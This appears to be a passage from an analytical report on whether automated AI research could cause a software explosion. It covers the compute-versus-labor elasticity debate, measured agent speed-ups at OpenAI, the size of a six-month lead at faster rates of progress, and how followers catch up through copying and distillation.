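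Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one company or country, because a single developer could run the whole feedback loop on its own machines. Expanding chip production involves toolmakers, mines, power companies and governments in many countries, so they expect it to spread the gains more widely.

### The dispute over compute for experiments

The main objection to a software explosion is that AI research depends on experiments. A researcher with an idea for a better training method has to train a model to see whether it works. A million automated researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips would spend much of their time waiting for results.

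Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If labor and compute matter equally at the start and σ is below 1, unlimited labor on fixed compute speeds up research by at most:

maximum speed-up = 2^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

| σ | Maximum speed-up of research |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2× |
| 0.7 | 5× |
| 0.8 | 16× |
| 0.9 | 512× |
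| 1 or more | No maximum |

A small change in σ therefore decides whether the software loop speeds up progress modestly or explosively, and nobody has measured σ well. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate it from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, labor could readily replace compute. When they allowed for the growing size of the experiments that matter, the same data indicated that it could not. In November 2025, Whitfill and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued that the debate rested on weaker data than most people realized and needed new experiments more than new models, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

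Eth and Davidson list ways AI researchers could make faster progress on the same hardware. They could choose their experiments more carefully, stop failing ones early, test ideas on small models, or improve an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch, which takes months. Better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. A developer that gave a fifth of 1.19 million H100e to research could do about 30 training runs of 10^26 operations each per year, or about 3,000 runs a hundredth of that size.

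How useful the 3,000 small runs would be depends on how well small results predict large ones. The transformer would have looked like a moderate improvement in a very small test. An algorithm that helps only at full scale would be easy to miss, and a developer with fixed hardware could not run larger tests to find it. This is a good reason to doubt that past rates of software progress would continue on fixed hardware, since developers made that progress while their compute was growing quickly. But Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats such algorithms as a plausible argument for or against an explosion, depending on the other assumptions.

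On August 7, 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the compute allocated to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models of that class fell by 59% over the following week. Researchers moved other work onto the chips, which made up for about 85% of the drop. A company whose researchers can fill idle chips that fast has more ideas to test than compute to test them with. These figures don't measure how valuable the replacement experiments were, so they are better evidence that chips are scarce than that more labor would be useless.

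Compute may not be the only limit. In a July 2026 report, Phil Trammell of Epoch AI argued that even millions of AI researchers could be slowed by how hard it is to divide a problem, coordinate the parts and combine the results. Two hundred researchers cannot finish a proof 200 times as fast as one could if every step depends on the one before. AI systems might organize large teams much better than people do, but models of an intelligence explosion have mostly left this out.

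### How much AI agents speed up research now

OpenAI's own figures show that AI already does a lot of the company's research work. In mid-August 2026, its research staff used 3.1 working days of AI agents' time for every human working day. Experiments per researcher were at their highest since tracking began in January 2025, but the company's compute had also grown, so the increase can't be attributed to agents alone. People still chose the priorities and judged the results, and they intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

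By October, OpenAI's agents were completing without help 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers gave them, up from 23% in March, according to the November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration*. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, four times the August figure. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the agents succeeded in 79% of their checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks involving code for running finished models.

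A simple calculation shows how these numbers might translate into speed. If agents did 46% of all research work instantly and nobody had to check it, only the other 54% would take time, and research would go about 1.9 times as fast. The real gain is probably smaller because researchers hand over the tasks that suit agents best, failed attempts take time, and experiments still need chips. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these measures and says compute may become a more important limit as others ease.

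Outside evidence also indicates a real but partial speed-up. Epoch AI found that contributors to OpenAI's Codex programming tool merged very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a study from the evaluation group METR, found that the abilities most useful for AI research were also becoming harder to measure. A developer's rivals may therefore learn late that its research has sped up.

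### A six-month lead at different speeds

Suppose two developers have equal hardware, but one's software is six months ahead. If software efficiency improves sixfold a year, the leader's software is √6, or about 2.4, times as efficient. On the scale used by Ho and colleagues, the leader's best model would be about 0.15 points better, roughly the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. The follower could make up for this with 2.4 times as much hardware, slightly less than the factor by which the world's stock grows in a year.

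Now suppose the leader automates its research, its software starts to improve several times as fast, and the follower reaches the same point six months later. The table shows the gap at that moment and the share of the two developers' combined hardware that the follower would need to match the leader.

| Leader's software progress | Leader's efficiency advantage | Hardware share the follower needs |
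|---|---|---|
| Today's pace | 2.4× | 71% |
| Three times as fast | 15× | 94% |
| Five times as fast | 88× | 99% |

The gap is still only six months, measured by how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the newsletter writer scaling01, distinguishes this from how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. When the leader's research runs at five times today's pace, that takes six months if the follower's research speeds up as much, and two and a half years if it doesn't speed up.

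An 88-fold advantage might not last. If software can improve only another 100-fold, then at five times today's pace the leader would reach that limit after about six months and the follower would catch up six months later. The leader would have a large advantage for several months, about as long as it takes to make a batch of chips. To keep an advantage afterwards, it would have to turn its software lead into something else, such as revenue, rented data centers or an early place in suppliers' queues. Renting is the quickest, and by the estimate in the section on existing capacity it might roughly double the leader's hardware in six months.

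If the limit is much further away, the leader could stay 88 times ahead for years, and waiting for chips would hardly matter to it. Davidson and Houlden's uncertainty about that distance therefore matters as much for the length of a lead as their uncertainty about *r*.

### How followers catch up

Software leads have so far been short because researchers publish papers, change jobs and talk to one another, which helps rivals copy new methods. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?* describes a cycle that has accompanied each major advance, from larger training runs to models that reason at length to agents. A leading laboratory jumps ahead with a new method, then others identify it, reproduce it and close the gap.

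Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, makes this easier. The follower gets much of the benefit of the stronger model's data and training without paying for them. In an early example that Epoch AI cites, DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT with about 3% of the training compute. A follower can distill a model without understanding the leader's methods.

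Since 2023 the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI. The companies behind the Chinese models often have far less hardware. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. According to Ho and colleagues' equation, training with a tenth of the compute lowers a model's score by about 0.39 points, equivalent to eight months of progress at the frontier. The difference in hardware could therefore explain the whole seven-month lag, which would mean that Chinese software was not behind. The comparison is rough because total spending is a poor guide to the size of a training run, and distilled models may do better on tests than in ordinary use.

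Estimates of a lead can quickly go out of date. In May 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Ten weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivaled Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on important tests, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Those tests were not all about hacking, so Amodei may still have been right. Even with a single consumer graphics card, users can run open models that are a year or less behind the frontier, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*.

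Copying would help much less during a software explosion, as Kokotajlo argued. At today's pace of software progress, a follower four months behind, the shortest lag that Epoch AI measured, has software 1.8 times less efficient than the leader's. At five times that pace, the same lag would leave its software 20 times less efficient. The leader might also keep its best models for its own research, so rivals couldn't distill them or learn from their release that a new method works. Spies or departing employees could still pass on the method, and a thief who copied a model would get the leader's current abilities at once, but not the data and tools for building the next version.

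However, a developer that keeps its best model to itself has less revenue to spend on chips. This might be worthwhile during a short software explosion, but if the explosion took several years, rivals could buy most of the new hardware in the meantime.
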